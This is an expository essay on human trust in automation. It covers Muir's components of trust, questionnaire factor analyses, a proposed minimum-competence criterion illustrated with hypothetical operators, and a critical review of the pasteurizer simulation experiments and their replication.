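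An experiment in Lee and Moray's 1992 paper suggests that operators distinguish between these grounds for trust. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and rated their trust on a separate scale for each. Changes in system performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. Whether a fault was present affected the process ratings most.

Researchers disagree about where predictability belongs. Lee and See put it under performance in their text, beside reliability and ability, but their table of earlier studies puts the "predictability" that Jennings named in 1967 under process, along with "consistency" from another study. Körber's combined dimension of understandability and predictability also corresponds to process. The two senses of the word illustrated by the scheduler probably explain much of this disagreement. A machine is predictable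 in its performance if its results are steady, but foreseeing what it will do next often requires some understanding of its process.

Dependability only partly fits Lee and See's category of process. They put it there because in both, a person attributes lasting qualities to the machine and no longer judges single acts, which agrees with Muir. But they add that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand, and Muir's dependability doesn't require that understanding. The scheduler, for example, can be judged dependable from its record even though its operators don't understand its process.

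The schemes also use the same words differently. According to Lee and See, Rempel's group used dependability to mean the degree to which behaviour is consistent, whereas Muir treated consistency as the sign of predictability.

### Faith in two questionnaires

Madsen and Gregor's scale measures faith, almost as Muir described it, through statements about a system's future ability, even in situations where nobody has tried it. Chancey and colleagues later used these statements to measure Lee and See's "purpose". Cui and colleagues object that overlapping ideas are not interchangeable. The example of the untried pump supports their objection, because its designer may have intended it to handle cream well and still have got the blades wrong.

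Jian and colleagues' scale has no faith component because of how they built it. Their students rated a list of words taken mostly from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. The researchers kept a word only if it was among the ten closest to trust, or the ten most opposed to it, for at least one kind of trust. "Faith" and "predictability" were on the list, but neither met this criterion. Thirty more participants, ten for each kind of trust, then rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the remaining 30 words. The researchers used the groups that emerged for automated systems to write 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "I can trust the system".

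The scale contains only one of Muir's three terms, dependability. That term was not on the list of words. The researchers introduced it at the last step, when they wrote "The system is dependable" to represent a group made up of "fidelity" and "loyalty."

This is weak evidence against faith as a component. The selection favoured words that mean nearly the same as trust, which a component of trust need not do. The participants were also thinking about automated systems in general, so no statement could describe a familiar machine in an unfamiliar situation. Still, it is a little surprising that the selection kept "love" and "friendship" but not "faith".

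Two operators might be equally confident about using the untried pump for milk, though only one would use it for cream. Madsen and Gregor's faith statements should distinguish them. On Jian and colleagues' scale they could easily get the same score, and a researcher would not learn which of them would take the risk. That scale also counts agreement with "I am familiar with the system" towards trust, whereas Körber's does not.

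Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings of how closely words were related to trust and to distrust, so they concluded that the two are opposite ends of one dimension and do not need separate scales. These ratings would not capture Rempel's distinction between distrust and low trust, because they concern what words mean, not how certain someone is about a particular outcome.

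### How many factors?

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many components a questionnaire measures. It identifies groups of statements, called factors, whose ratings rise and fall together across people. If people who give a machine high marks for predictability nearly always give it high marks for dependability, the two sets of statements will form one factor, even if predictability and dependability are distinct ideas.

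Razin and Feigh found 62 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers. About half treat trust as a single factor. Among the rest, they list 15 whose reliability and validity had been adequately reported. These have between two and eight relevant factors each, counting influences on trust as well as parts of it. The scales of Muir, of Madsen and Gregor, and of Jian and colleagues are not on the list, although Jian and colleagues' scale was the most used, appearing in about a fifth of the experimental papers reviewed. A scale could be missing because nobody had published the necessary checks, rather than because it had failed them.

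Razin and Feigh also describe a factor that many questionnaires share, "faith in technology", which is a general attitude formed before encountering a particular machine. Muir's faith is about how one particular machine will behave in the future, so someone who is suspicious of technology in general can still have plenty of faith in a pump they know well.

Cui and colleagues tested the three-part division more directly. They wrote 21 statements to cover Lee and See's three headings, including some on predictability, dependability and faith, and gave them to people in China. The first 326 respondents answered about highly automated cars, which none of them had used. Their answers formed two factors, one combining the statements about performance, process and the designer's intentions, and the other combining those about faith and benevolence. A second group of 300 gave answers about a less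 automated car that formed much the same pattern.

When the second group rated phone navigation, which nearly all of them had used, three factors appeared. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that trust has two dimensions before use and three afterwards. This is plausible, because people who have never used a machine have little basis for separating what it does from how it works. But, as they acknowledge, the study compared different products, so the extra factor may reflect the difference between cars and navigation rather than experience.

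The extra factors are also weak. In the first round, one factor accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers and the other for 6 per cent. Researchers usually keep a factor if it explains more variation than an average single statement does, which corresponds to a value above 1. The smaller factor reached 1.03, and the third factor for navigation reached 1.06. That third factor consisted of a statement about the system's design, the one about dependability and one about using the system within its limits, which had been written to measure purpose. A statement about understanding the mechanism was grouped with those about faith. The process factor's internal consistency was 0.62, below the researchers' minimum of 0.7.

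Faith came out as the most distinct of Muir's components, separate from reliability in both rounds and again for navigation. Some of this may be due to wording, because most of the faith and benevolence statements open with "Even if" or "When I am not sure". Razin and Feigh caution that similarly worded statements tend to cluster for that reason alone. One of the faith statements is also about behaviour, namely that the respondent would try the system on a problem even when unsure whether it was built for it. People who agree are willing to rely on the machine, but they might be willing only out of curiosity.

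Predictability fared worst. Cui and colleagues started with two statements about it, that the system's performance is stable and that its behaviour can be predicted. Neither is in the final questionnaire for people who have used a machine or in the one for people who haven't.

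## The criterion of competence

Predictability, dependability and faith are grounds for expecting something of a machine. The criterion of competence is the standard those expectations must meet before a person trusts it. For example, an operator may believe, on excellent evidence, that a decision aid gives the right answer nine times in ten, but must still decide whether that is good enough.

### What the 1987 paper recommended

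The idea goes back to Muir's 1987 paper on decision aids. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023), a doctoral thesis on image-recognition software, lists Muir's four recommendations for improving calibration. Designers should help users perceive a system's trustworthiness, modify "the users' criterion for trustworthiness", help users allocate tasks and make decisions, and deal with particular sources of poor calibration. This is Ingram's summary, but the separate recommendations for perception and criterion are good evidence that Muir distinguished between seeing how trustworthy a machine is and having a standard to judge it by.

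The summary also implies that the criterion belongs to the user and can change. It omits the rest of the claim credited to Muir, that the criterion is a minimum level of competence and differs from person to person. Both are natural readings of the phrase, but the phrase alone does not establish them.

Ingram's explanation of the recommendation blurs the distinction. He says designers modify the criterion by showing users how reliable the system is and where its limits lie, so that they have realistic expectations of its competence. But a user who learns that a system is right 90 per cent of the time has a better estimate of its competence and must still decide whether 90 per cent is enough. The difficulty comes from the word "expect", which can mean either predict or require. A teacher may expect a pupil's homework on Friday, in the sense of requiring it then, and also expect it to be late,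 in the sense of predicting that it will be.

Forecasts and demands affect each other. Lee cites 2002 research by Dzindolet and colleagues to support the claim that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it proves imperfect. People who had only forecast perfection would learn from the machine's first error that their estimate was too high, but they might still find the machine good enough. For people who had demanded perfection, one error would rule the machine out. Learning that all such machines make mistakes might then persuade them to demand less, so information about reliability would have changed their criterion.

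The criterion is missing from the 1994 table that Lee reproduces and from the formula that accompanies Muir's definition, which adds up a person's expectations but sets no minimum for the total. Later work, such as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) and *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, cites the 1987 paper mainly in connection with calibration. But calibration concerns only how accurately a person predicts the machine's performance, and a driver could predict a car's performance perfectly and still refuse to use it.

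### Four premises

Spelled out, the proposal has four premises:

1. A person forms an estimate of the machine's competence.
2. The person holds a minimum level of competence.
3. If the estimate is below the minimum, the person judges the machine untrustworthy.
4. The minimum differs from person to person.

Because the person compares the minimum with an estimate, which may be mistaken, a good machine can fail and a bad one can pass.

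The estimate also depends on what the person counts as success. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* distinguishes a false alarm, which has no apparent cause, from a nuisance alert, which is technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem. Suppose that of 100 alerts, 60 are useful, 30 are nuisances and 10 are false. One controller might say that the system was right 90 times and another that it was right 60 times, without either having misperceived anything. If both require 80 per cent, they are requiring different things. Comparing a person's estimate with their minimum therefore makes sense only when the two figures use the same measure of success.

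The minimum turns a degree of trust into a yes-or-no judgment about whether to trust the machine. It also prevents the machine's other merits from making up for incompetence. Muir's sum does not prevent this, and the product of her three expectations does so only partly. Suppose one pump gets 4 out of 10 for competence and 10 for both persistence and responsibility, while another gets 6 for competence and 7 for each of the others. The less competent pump has the higher sum (24 against 20) and the higher product (400 against 294), but an operator who requires at least 5 for competence would reject it.

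Comparing estimated competence with a minimum makes the verdict change abruptly. If the minimum is 80 per cent, a fall in the estimate from 99 to 81 does not change the verdict, but a further fall to 79 reverses it. The experiments described in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) found that trust has several, possibly continuous, levels, but a person can hold a graded estimate and still reach an all-or-nothing verdict. According to the *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, there is some evidence that certain air traffic controllers think of a system as either working or not, rather than in terms of trust, and will not use it again after a critical failure. Their standard may differ in kind from Muir's, because rejecting a system after one critical failure suggests a limit on how serious an error may be, whereas a minimum level of competence is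 more naturally a limit on how common errors may be.

The rule applies only to machines below the minimum competence. An operator may consider a machine competent enough and still distrust it, perhaps because they doubt the manufacturer's motives. Competence is therefore necessary for judging a machine trustworthy, but may not be sufficient. Ingram's phrase, "criterion for trustworthiness", is broad enough to include a separate minimum for responsibility. Competence is the obvious place to start because *Trust in automation. Part II* links it closely with trust.

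Two people can agree on every fact about a machine's performance and still disagree about whether to trust it if they require different minimum levels of competence. If everyone had the same minimum, they would disagree only when their estimates of the machine's competence differed, and at least one of those estimates would be wrong.

### Four operators

This example uses invented figures and is not in Muir's notation. A machine gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Four operators use it for the same job and are concerned only with its competence.

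| Operator | Believes the machine is right | Requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | Trustworthy |
| B | 90% | 88% | Trustworthy |
| C | 90% | 97% | Untrustworthy |
| D | 75% | 80% | Untrustworthy |

A and C may have watched the same decisions for a year and kept the same tally, yet they reach opposite verdicts. More experience will not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what the machine does.

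A and B agree about the machine for now, but B will tolerate a much smaller decline. If the machine falls to 87 per cent and both operators notice, B will reject it and A will not. A small fault could therefore cause their first disagreement about the machine.

C and D both distrust the machine, C because of a demanding criterion and D because of a mistaken estimate. A manager who knew only that both had rejected it could not tell which explanation applied to whom. To find out, the manager would have to ask each of them how often they think the machine is right and how often it would have to be right for them to trust it.

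Improving the machine would not necessarily reveal the difference between C and D. Suppose D continues to underestimate its accuracy by 15 points. If an upgrade raised accuracy to 96 per cent, D would believe it was 81 per cent and accept the machine, while C would still require 97. If the upgrade raised accuracy to 98 per cent, both would accept it. Showing them accurate records of the original machine would reveal the difference, because D would raise the estimate to 90 per cent and accept the machine, while C would learn nothing new and still reject it. The choice of remedy for poorly calibrated trust depends on this difference.

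D could have observed every error correctly and still ended up with the wrong estimate. D may have seen only 20 of the machine's decisions, 5 of which were wrong. A machine with 90 per cent accuracy has about a 4 per cent chance of making at least 5 errors in 20 independent decisions, so among a few dozen new operators one or two would probably have such a start. By contrast, there is a 12 per cent chance that the machine makes no errors in its first 20 decisions, and in that case even C might trust it for a while.

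Mistakes can also cancel out. Operator E, like C, requires 97 per cent but believes that the machine is right 98 per cent of the time, and so accepts it, as A does. If E learns the true figure, E will reject the machine. Accurate information can therefore make people less willing to accept a machine, even when they understand the information correctly.

The same ambiguity arises when operators accept a bad machine. Suppose another machine is right only 70 per cent of the time and two operators accept it. One believes it is right 90 per cent of the time and requires 80 per cent. The other knows the true figure and requires only 60 per cent. Only the first operator is mistaken about how reliable the machine is.

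C can distrust a machine and still be perfectly calibrated because "trust" is used for both an expectation, as Muir defined it, and a favourable verdict. On her definition, A, B and C trust the machine equally, and only D is poorly calibrated. A, B and C apply the criterion only when they move from their expectation to a verdict.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes focusing on how accurately people assess a system's trustworthiness. It calls this problem "conceptually upstream" of trust calibration, a concept that researchers have defined and measured in many ways. Such research would detect D's mistake, but it could not explain why C refuses to use the machine, because C's assessment of it is exact.

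### How a criterion can be wrong

D's estimate of 75 per cent is wrong because the machine is right 90 per cent of the time. A criterion is a demand on the machine rather than a description of it, so it can be unsuitable for the job but not inaccurate.

Consider an operator who can either accept each of the machine's answers or check it first. Suppose that a check costs *c* minutes and catches every error, that an uncaught error costs *k* minutes, and that the machine is right with probability *p*. Accepting an answer unchecked then costs (1 − *p*)*k* minutes on average. This is less than the cost of checking when:

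*p* > 1 − *c*/*k*

The right-hand side is the criterion an operator should have if time is all that matters. If a check takes one minute and an uncaught error wastes five, the criterion is 80 per cent, which is A's figure. B's 88 per cent would suit a job in which an uncaught error wastes a little over eight minutes, and C's 97 per cent would suit one in which it wastes about 33.

If each error wastes five minutes, C's criterion is too strict, because C spends 100 minutes checking 100 answers to catch 10 errors that would have wasted 50 minutes. If each error wastes 33 minutes, A's criterion is too lax, because A avoids 100 minutes of checking but loses 330 minutes to errors. Neither operator has a false belief about the machine, but they may be wrong about how much time an error wastes, or may never have thought about it.

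The formula also implies that one person should have different criteria for different jobs. Ingram compares a plant identification app with a system that checks mammograms for breast cancer, both of which use similar technology to classify images. A hobbyist loses little if the app confuses two flowers, but a diagnostic error can be critical, and Ingram suggests that users may lose more trust when the cancer system makes a mistake. A doctor who accepts 80 per cent from the app and demands far more from the cancer system is therefore being consistent. To find out whether two people have different standards, a researcher has to ask them about the same job with the same consequences. Even then, an operator whose managers will blame them for any error has more to lose than one who won't be blamed.

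The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describe a framework by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people's use of an automated aid depends on how reliable they think it is compared with how reliable they think they would be without it. Under this rule, the reliability an operator requires of the aid rises with the operator's self-confidence. A change in self-confidence can therefore reverse the choice even if the machine and the operator's opinion of it stay the same.

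A criterion that no available machine can meet is unrealistic, but it may still be correct. If an error would kill someone and a careful person almost never makes one, the operator should keep rejecting machines until a good enough one exists. Lowering the criterion here would make the operator more accepting and the work more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to aim for realistic estimates of a machine's competence, but it is doubtful that the criterion should be realistic too.

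Behaviour is as ambiguous a sign of a person's criterion as it is of trust, partly because incentives also affect whether people use a machine. Ingram describes an experiment by Verame and colleagues (2016) with an automated system that detected handwriting. People whose pay depended on the system's performance were more likely to work with it, while those on a fixed payment were more likely to do the task by hand, which reportedly took the least effort. The fixed payment gave people little reason to do anything but what was easiest, which could explain the difference even if both groups had the same minimum and the same estimate of the system's competence.

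### The general tendency to trust machines

Some people trust machines in general more readily than others do. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed studies of trust in automation in 2015, called this dispositional trust. Lee describes it as an enduring overall tendency shaped by factors including gender, cultural background, age and personality. A person with a trusting disposition may have a high opinion of machines they have not yet used, so the disposition does not necessarily imply a low criterion.

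Suppose operator F assumes that any new machine will be right 95 per cent of the time but requires 97 per cent, while operator G assumes 70 per cent and requires only 60. On the first day F rejects the machine and G accepts it, even though F has a much higher opinion of machines in general.

Experience should change people's estimates of a machine's competence more than the criteria they hold it to. Suppose F and G each give their starting belief the weight of 20 observed decisions, then watch the machine get 180 out of 200 right. F's new estimate is (19 + 180)/220, or about 90 per cent, and G's is (14 + 180)/220, or about 88. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to about 2, but neither has a reason from the machine's record to change what they require, so F still rejects the machine and G still accepts it. If two people's verdicts converge as they watch the same machine, they probably began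 with different estimates, but if the verdicts still differ after long shared experience, different criteria are the likelier explanation.

Surveys of general attitudes do not usually separate the two. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports a survey by the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in which over 60 per cent of air traffic controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new air traffic control technology. Managers had tended to expect controllers to be distrustful. The answers suggest that the managers were wrong about the controllers' general attitude, but not how accurate a particular tool would have to be before those controllers accepted it.

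A person may also hold machines and people to different standards. Ingram describes 2015 research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw a forecasting error were much more likely to lose confidence in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake. They may demand more of algorithms, or they may set the same minimum for both but lower their estimate of the algorithm further because they think a program will repeat a mistake that a person would learn from. Madhavan and Wiegmann, whose 2007 comparison Ingram also describes, argue that people expect machines to perform more consistently than human advisers. Here too, "expect" could mean "predict" or "demand", and a loss of confidence after an error is compatible with both.

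## The pasteurizer experiments

Muir and Moray ran both experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* on PASTEURIZER, a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes raw milk. Lee ran a newly programmed version at the University of Tsukuba in Japan with two groups, the first of 12 male students and the second of 12 engineering undergraduates, half of them women. Lee kept the original plant's layout and heat-transfer values, so the results can be compared with Muir and Moray's, though not in every respect.

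### The plant

Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump sends it through a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve after the heater directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat as finished product. Cooler milk is still unpasteurized and returns to the main vat for another pass. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste.

The valve is automatic, and the operator adjusts the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. Only the pump can be switched between automatic control, which matches the rate at which raw milk arrives, and manual control, in which the operator types in a target rate.

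A faster pump gives the milk less time in the heater, so if an operator raises the rate without adding steam, milk will soon start going back to the vat. If the operator adds steam and then slows the pump, the milk may burn.

The operator also has to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, and the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry. If milk arrives at 20 litres a second, the pump removes 22, and none returns from the heater, the vat will be empty in a little over four minutes.

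The screen shows a score equal to the amount of pasteurized milk divided by all the milk that has left the main vat. On its own, this score would reward an operator who pumped very little milk and heated it carefully. The instruction to keep the vat near 500 litres prevents that, because the pump has to keep up with the milk coming in.

Muir recruited graduate students with experience in process control or thermodynamics for one experiment and engineering graduate students for the other. According to Lee's comparison of the studies, the original study had six operators, all men, who trained for at least seven sessions and had to reach a score of 80 per cent. They could earn a bonus, whereas Lee paid a fixed 2,460 yen a session.

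Lee's first group needed nearly ten training sessions on average, and one operator needed 17. Even after this training, three of the 12 let the plant crash during the experiment, as did two of the engineering group. Lee excluded their data, so the results describe only the nine people in the first group and the ten in the engineering group who could keep the plant running.

### Faults in the pump and its display

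The experiment that Lee copied combined three kinds of pump control with three kinds of display. The pump delivered exactly the rate requested, or had a constant or variable error. The display of its rate was accurate, wrong by a constant percentage, or wrong by a varying amount. Operators ran a separate plant for each of the nine combinations. In the original experiment and in Lee's first group, every operator ran each plant four times, while the engineering group ran each plant once.

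In Lee's version, the constant error was 10 per cent. A pump with this fault ran at 22 litres a second when the operator asked for 20. The variable error in control was random, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, so a request for 20 litres usually produced something between 19.2 and 20.8. A display with a constant error showed a rate 10 per cent above the pump's actual rate. If the pump and the display both had constant errors, a request for 20 litres produced 22 and the screen showed 24.2.

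Switching to manual did not remove a control fault, because the fault was in the pump's response to its target. Lee warned operators that equipment problems might make either mode less effective. Under manual control, operators could compensate for a constant error by setting a target of 18.2 litres to get 20.

An operator cannot identify the fault from the pump's display alone. A pump that runs 10 per cent fast with an accurate display shows 22 litres when set to 20, and so does an exact pump whose display reads 10 per cent high. To tell the two apart, the operator has to watch the main vat, which drains faster than expected only if the pump is running fast.

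After each run, operators answered each questionnaire item by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "none at all" or "not at all" to "extremely high". Lee translated Muir and Moray's items into Japanese and asked only about the pump.

| Rating | What the operator judged |
|---|---|
| Competence | How far the pump performs its function properly and produces the requested flow |
| Predictability | How far its behaviour is foreseeable from moment to moment |
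| Dependability | How far one can count on it to do its job |
| Responsibility | How far it performs its intended task in the system and maintains the volume |
| Reliability over time | How similarly it responds to similar circumstances at different times |
| Faith | How far it will be able to cope with other system states in the future |
| Trust in control | How far the operator trusts it to respond accurately |
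| Trust in display | How far the operator trusts the accuracy of its display |
| Overall trust | How far the operator trusts the pump |

The program also recorded the score, the number of times the operator changed the pump's rate and the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode.

### Which faults lowered trust

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the whole system's performance. In Lee's summary of the original ratings, operators trusted an exact pump most, one with a constant error less, and one with a variable error least. The order was the same for errors in the display.

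Operators who lowered their ratings of a pump because of a harmless fault were not necessarily making a mistake. The fault did not affect how much milk came out, but a wobble that does no harm today may come from a worn part that will fail next month.

Lee's results show in more detail which faults mattered. The table gives average overall trust out of 100, calculated from the figures for the nine plants.

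| Group and location of fault | No error | Constant error | Variable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, control | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| First group, display | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Engineering group, control | 81 | 76 | 81 |
| Engineering group, display | 84 | 80 | 75 |

In both groups, the results follow the original order for the display, with variable errors worst, but not for control, where the variable error made almost no difference to the averages. Only the display's effect on overall trust was statistically significant.

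Output followed a different pattern. A constant error in control cut the average score from about 95 per cent to 91 in the first group and from about 90 to 84 in the engineering group, but it did not significantly lower overall trust. A variable error in the display lowered trust by eight or nine points but had no significant effect on the score. So Lee's operators, too, lost trust because of a fault that did little harm. They also kept most of their trust after a fault that reduced their output, which is harder to reconcile with Muir and Moray's claim that any sign of incompetence reduces trust.

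The faults in Lee's plant may have been harder to see. Lee set the usual pump rate at 20 litres a second, following sample values in the 1996 paper, but that paper's picture of the screen shows a rate of 80. Going from 80 to 20 shrinks a constant error of 10 per cent from eight litres a second to two, and a typical variable error from 1.6 to 0.4. An operator who is also adjusting the steam could easily miss a change of 0.4.

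How much trust falls depends on more than the size of the fault. Lee and See describe trust as a non-linear function of performance, and cite Muir and Moray's finding that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. If one pump is always 1 per cent out, and another is exact on nine days out of ten but 10 per cent out on the other, their average error is the same, but operators who judge by the worst behaviour will trust the second pump less. They may be right to do so if large errors are disproportionately harmful, for example because only a large error takes the milk outside the temperature limits.

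### Competence and overall trust

Muir and Moray used regression, which estimates how closely one rating follows another, to find that competence was a better guide to overall trust than responsibility. According to Lee, this held for all nine plants except the one with a constant error in control and a variable error in the display. The same plant was the only exception in Lee's first group, where responsibility was usually the better guide.

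Lee suggests that whether competence or responsibility is the better guide to trust depends on how people run the pump. In the first group, three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode. Competence was the better guide for the manual operators, who had good reason to care whether the pump delivered the rates they kept typing in. Responsibility was the better guide for those who used the automatic mode. This would fit the original result, since Muir and Moray's operators kept the pump in automatic mode only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in Lee's first group.

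The engineering group's results don't fit this explanation well. That group also ran the pump mostly by hand, using automatic mode only 27 per cent of the time, yet responsibility was still the better predictor of trust for seven of the nine plants. Lee's interviews suggest that the operators' aims may be the explanation instead. Seven of 11 said a high score mattered most for their trust in the pump, and for all seven, responsibility had the strongest correlation with trust. The other four cared most about understanding how the plant worked. For two of them competence had the strongest correlation with trust, and for the other two responsibility did. With so few people, either explanation could be wrong.

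A more general problem with explaining one rating by another is that the same person marked all the lines on the same sheet, just after seeing the same score. An operator who was pleased with the run might mark everything a little higher, and the ratings would rise and fall together even if competence had no influence on trust. The items also overlap, since anyone who believes that the pump produces the requested flow can hardly deny trusting it to respond accurately, which is the wording of the item on trust in control.

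The effect of the faults is much better evidence. The experimenter decided which plants would have faults, so an operator's mood could not have caused them. If ratings of trust are lower for the faulty plants, the faults are the likely reason. That shows that the pump's actual performance affects trust, but not that operators first judge its competence and then base their trust on that judgment. The claim that trust depends mainly on perceived competence still rests on the correlations between ratings.

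### How far distrust spreads

Operators rated the pump's control and its display separately, so Muir and Moray could see whether distrust of one affected the other. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but it did not extend to an independent component in the same plant or to other plants. Lee notes that the later questionnaire left out the three-way valve because the original experiments found no significant effect for it.

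The finding about other plants matters because each operator ran all nine. If one bad pump had made operators trust the next one less, the ratings of each plant would have depended partly on the plants before it.

Lee and See call the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes functional specificity. An operator who saw a faulty display would distrust only that display if specificity were very high, and the whole plant, including the valve, if it were very low. Muir and Moray's operators were in between, which suggests that they trusted or distrusted the pump as a whole. John Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment is consistent with this, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

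But operators may have had a good reason to link the pump's two functions. They learn what the pump is doing largely from its display. When the display jumps about, they cannot be sure that the pump is holding its rate, so they should be less confident in its control even if they suspect that only the display is at fault. On this explanation, distrust spreads between functions that operators judge from the same evidence. It does not spread from the pump to the valve because they can judge the valve separately, by seeing the temperature of the milk and where it goes.

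An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the rates of two independent pumps on one faulty screen. If distrust is limited to the faulty component, operators should distrust the screen but still trust both pumps. If distrust extends to whatever operators judge using that component, they should also lose trust in the control of both pumps.

Lee's results give some support to the second explanation. In the engineering group, average trust in the pump's control was 81 with an accurate display and 69 when the display had a variable error, although the display had no influence on how the pump ran. The evidence that faults in control reduced trust in the display was weaker. Trust in the display fell from 71 to 64 when control had a constant error, but did not fall when the error was variable. A conventional test found this effect significant, but Lee's Bayesian analysis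 gave a Bayes factor of 0.34, which means the ratings were about three times as likely if faults in control had no effect on trust in the display as if they had one.

The first group's separate ratings of control and display showed no significant effects. In interviews, nine of the group's 12 operators said they had noticed errors but could not say how errors in control differed from errors in the display. Operators who can't tell which component is faulty can't limit their distrust to that component. Lee reports that Muir and Moray's operators could detect both the errors and the discrepancies they caused, so this confusion probably explains less of the original result.

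The finding that distrust did not spread to independent components is less certain than the finding that it spread within a component. With six operators, a standard test detects an average change in ratings only if it is at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If a faulty pump lowered trust in the valve by ten points on average, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the test would usually miss the effect.

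The word "pump" was ambiguous. After the engineering group first used the automatic controller, Lee checked what they understood by "the pump system". If they took it to mean the automatic controller or the whole pasteurizer, the experimenter asked them to think of the pump itself from then on.

### Trust and use of the automatic mode

*Trust in automation. Part II* reports a high correlation between trust and use, although the operators kept the pump in automatic mode for only 12 per cent of the time. These findings are compatible because a correlation depends on how use varies with trust, and average use can still be low. For example, if an operator uses the automatic mode for a quarter of the time with a good pump and never with a bad one, use follows trust closely even though the operator works mostly by hand.

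Lee found a much weaker relationship. The correlation between overall trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31 in the first group and 0.09, which was not statistically significant, in the engineering group. The correlation between trust and how often participants changed the pump's rate by hand was −0.48 in the first group but only −0.08 in the engineering group.

The engineering group's answers to two further questions help explain this. After each plant, Lee asked whether they trusted the pump and whether they preferred automatic or manual control. They said they trusted the pump in 75 of 90 cases, but preferred the automatic mode in only 27. These answers are consistent because the operator needs the pump in either mode, and can trust it completely while still wanting to choose its rate.

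Self-confidence made a modest difference. Operators spent 31 per cent of the time in automatic mode in the 33 cases where they rated their trust in the pump above their confidence in operating it, and 25 per cent in the 49 cases where their self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from only ten people, and a few with strong habits could have produced it.

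The same caution applies to all the correlations based on repeated ratings. The first group's correlation of 0.31 comes from 324 pairs of measurements, since nine operators each ran nine plants four times. If all 324 pairs were independent, any correlation above about 0.11 would be statistically significant. But each operator gave 36 of the ratings, and ratings from the same person are not independent. If Lee had averaged each operator's results and compared the nine operators, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.67 to be significant. The original has the same problem with fewer people, since its 216 ratings came from six operators who ran each plant four times.

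Pooling the ratings can also produce a correlation when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one operator always uses the automatic mode and rates the pump between 85 and 95, while another always uses manual and rates it between 65 and 75. Across all their runs, high trust goes with automatic control, even though neither operator ever switched modes. In Lee's first group, three operators never left manual mode and three never left automatic. The automatic operators had higher average trust, but with three operators in each mode, the test Lee used could not have given a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if all three automatic operators had rated the pump above all three manual ones, chance alone would produce a separation that complete, in either direction, one time in ten.

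Muir and Moray's claim is about what operators do when they lose trust in a pump, so the best test is to compare how each operator controls different pumps. Operators also rated the pump only after they had chosen how to control it. If a low rating after one run predicted less automatic control in the next, that would be better evidence that trust influences use.

Lee's comparison of automatic use between studies has a related weakness. The test of the difference between 12 per cent and 64 per cent gave a t statistic of about 50, which would be extraordinary for groups this small. Its 16 degrees of freedom match nine plant averages from each study, so the test seems to leave out the variation between individual operators. They ranged from never using automatic control to using nothing else. The two groups probably did differ, but the evidence is much weaker than the t statistic implies.

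### Trust and monitoring

Lee and See point out that operators who monitor trusted automation less, as Muir and Moray's did, will miss some of its occasional faults, so their trust could keep growing despite them. They also note that an operator can judge an automatic pump controller only while it is controlling the pump, so someone who distrusts it and switches to manual control loses the chance to find out that it works.

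Less monitoring can lead to too much trust, depending on how the operator keeps count of faults. Suppose a pump has 20 faults in a 40-hour week, each lasting a minute. An operator who glances at the display every two minutes will catch about ten of them, and one who looks every ten minutes will catch about two. If they judge the pump by the number of faults they remember, the second operator will think it is five times as reliable. But if they judge it by the share of glances that revealed a fault, both will arrive at one in 120 (ten in 1,200 glances and two in 240), though the second will be less sure of the figure.

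## Which component comes first: the predicted order, the reversal and the replications

Muir expected operators' trust in a new machine to rest first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith. She and Moray tested this prediction and found the opposite order. Researchers who later repeated the experiment found neither order. Dependability was usually the component most closely related to trust, from the first run to the last.

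### The predicted order

The predicted order comes from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's theory of trust between partners, in which each component builds on the one before. As Lee describes the theory, partners first learn to anticipate each other's behaviour because it has been consistent. As the relationship develops, they take risks with each other and learn about each other's character, so they come to trust the person rather than particular acts. Faith comes last because people base it partly on predictability and dependability, and need it in situations where good behaviour in the past doesn't guarantee the same in future.

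The same reasoning applies to a pump. An operator has to see some of the pump's behaviour before inferring a lasting tendency from it, and has little reason to expect the pump to handle cream if it has handled milk badly.

But this argument is about when evidence becomes available, and people don't always wait for evidence. Someone who starts work at the dairy with a high opinion of modern pumps has a kind of faith in this one before seeing it work. Muir seems to have allowed for this. According to Lee, she thought that personality has a large influence on faith, and operators have their personalities before they have any experience with the machine.

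Rempel and colleagues had not watched couples go through the three stages either, so the order was an assumption of their theory.

### The reversal

Operators in Muir and Moray's study rated the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust.

Lee, who followed the same procedure, describes three points at which to run this analysis: after the first training session, after the last one, and after the last run of a fault-free plant in the main experiment. In Muir and Moray's data, faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

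A common explanation is that people start out assuming that machines work well. New operators have no record to go on, so their trust depends on how strongly they assume this. As they gain experience, they base their trust on what they have seen the pump do instead. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that a written description can give people faith in a machine they have never used.

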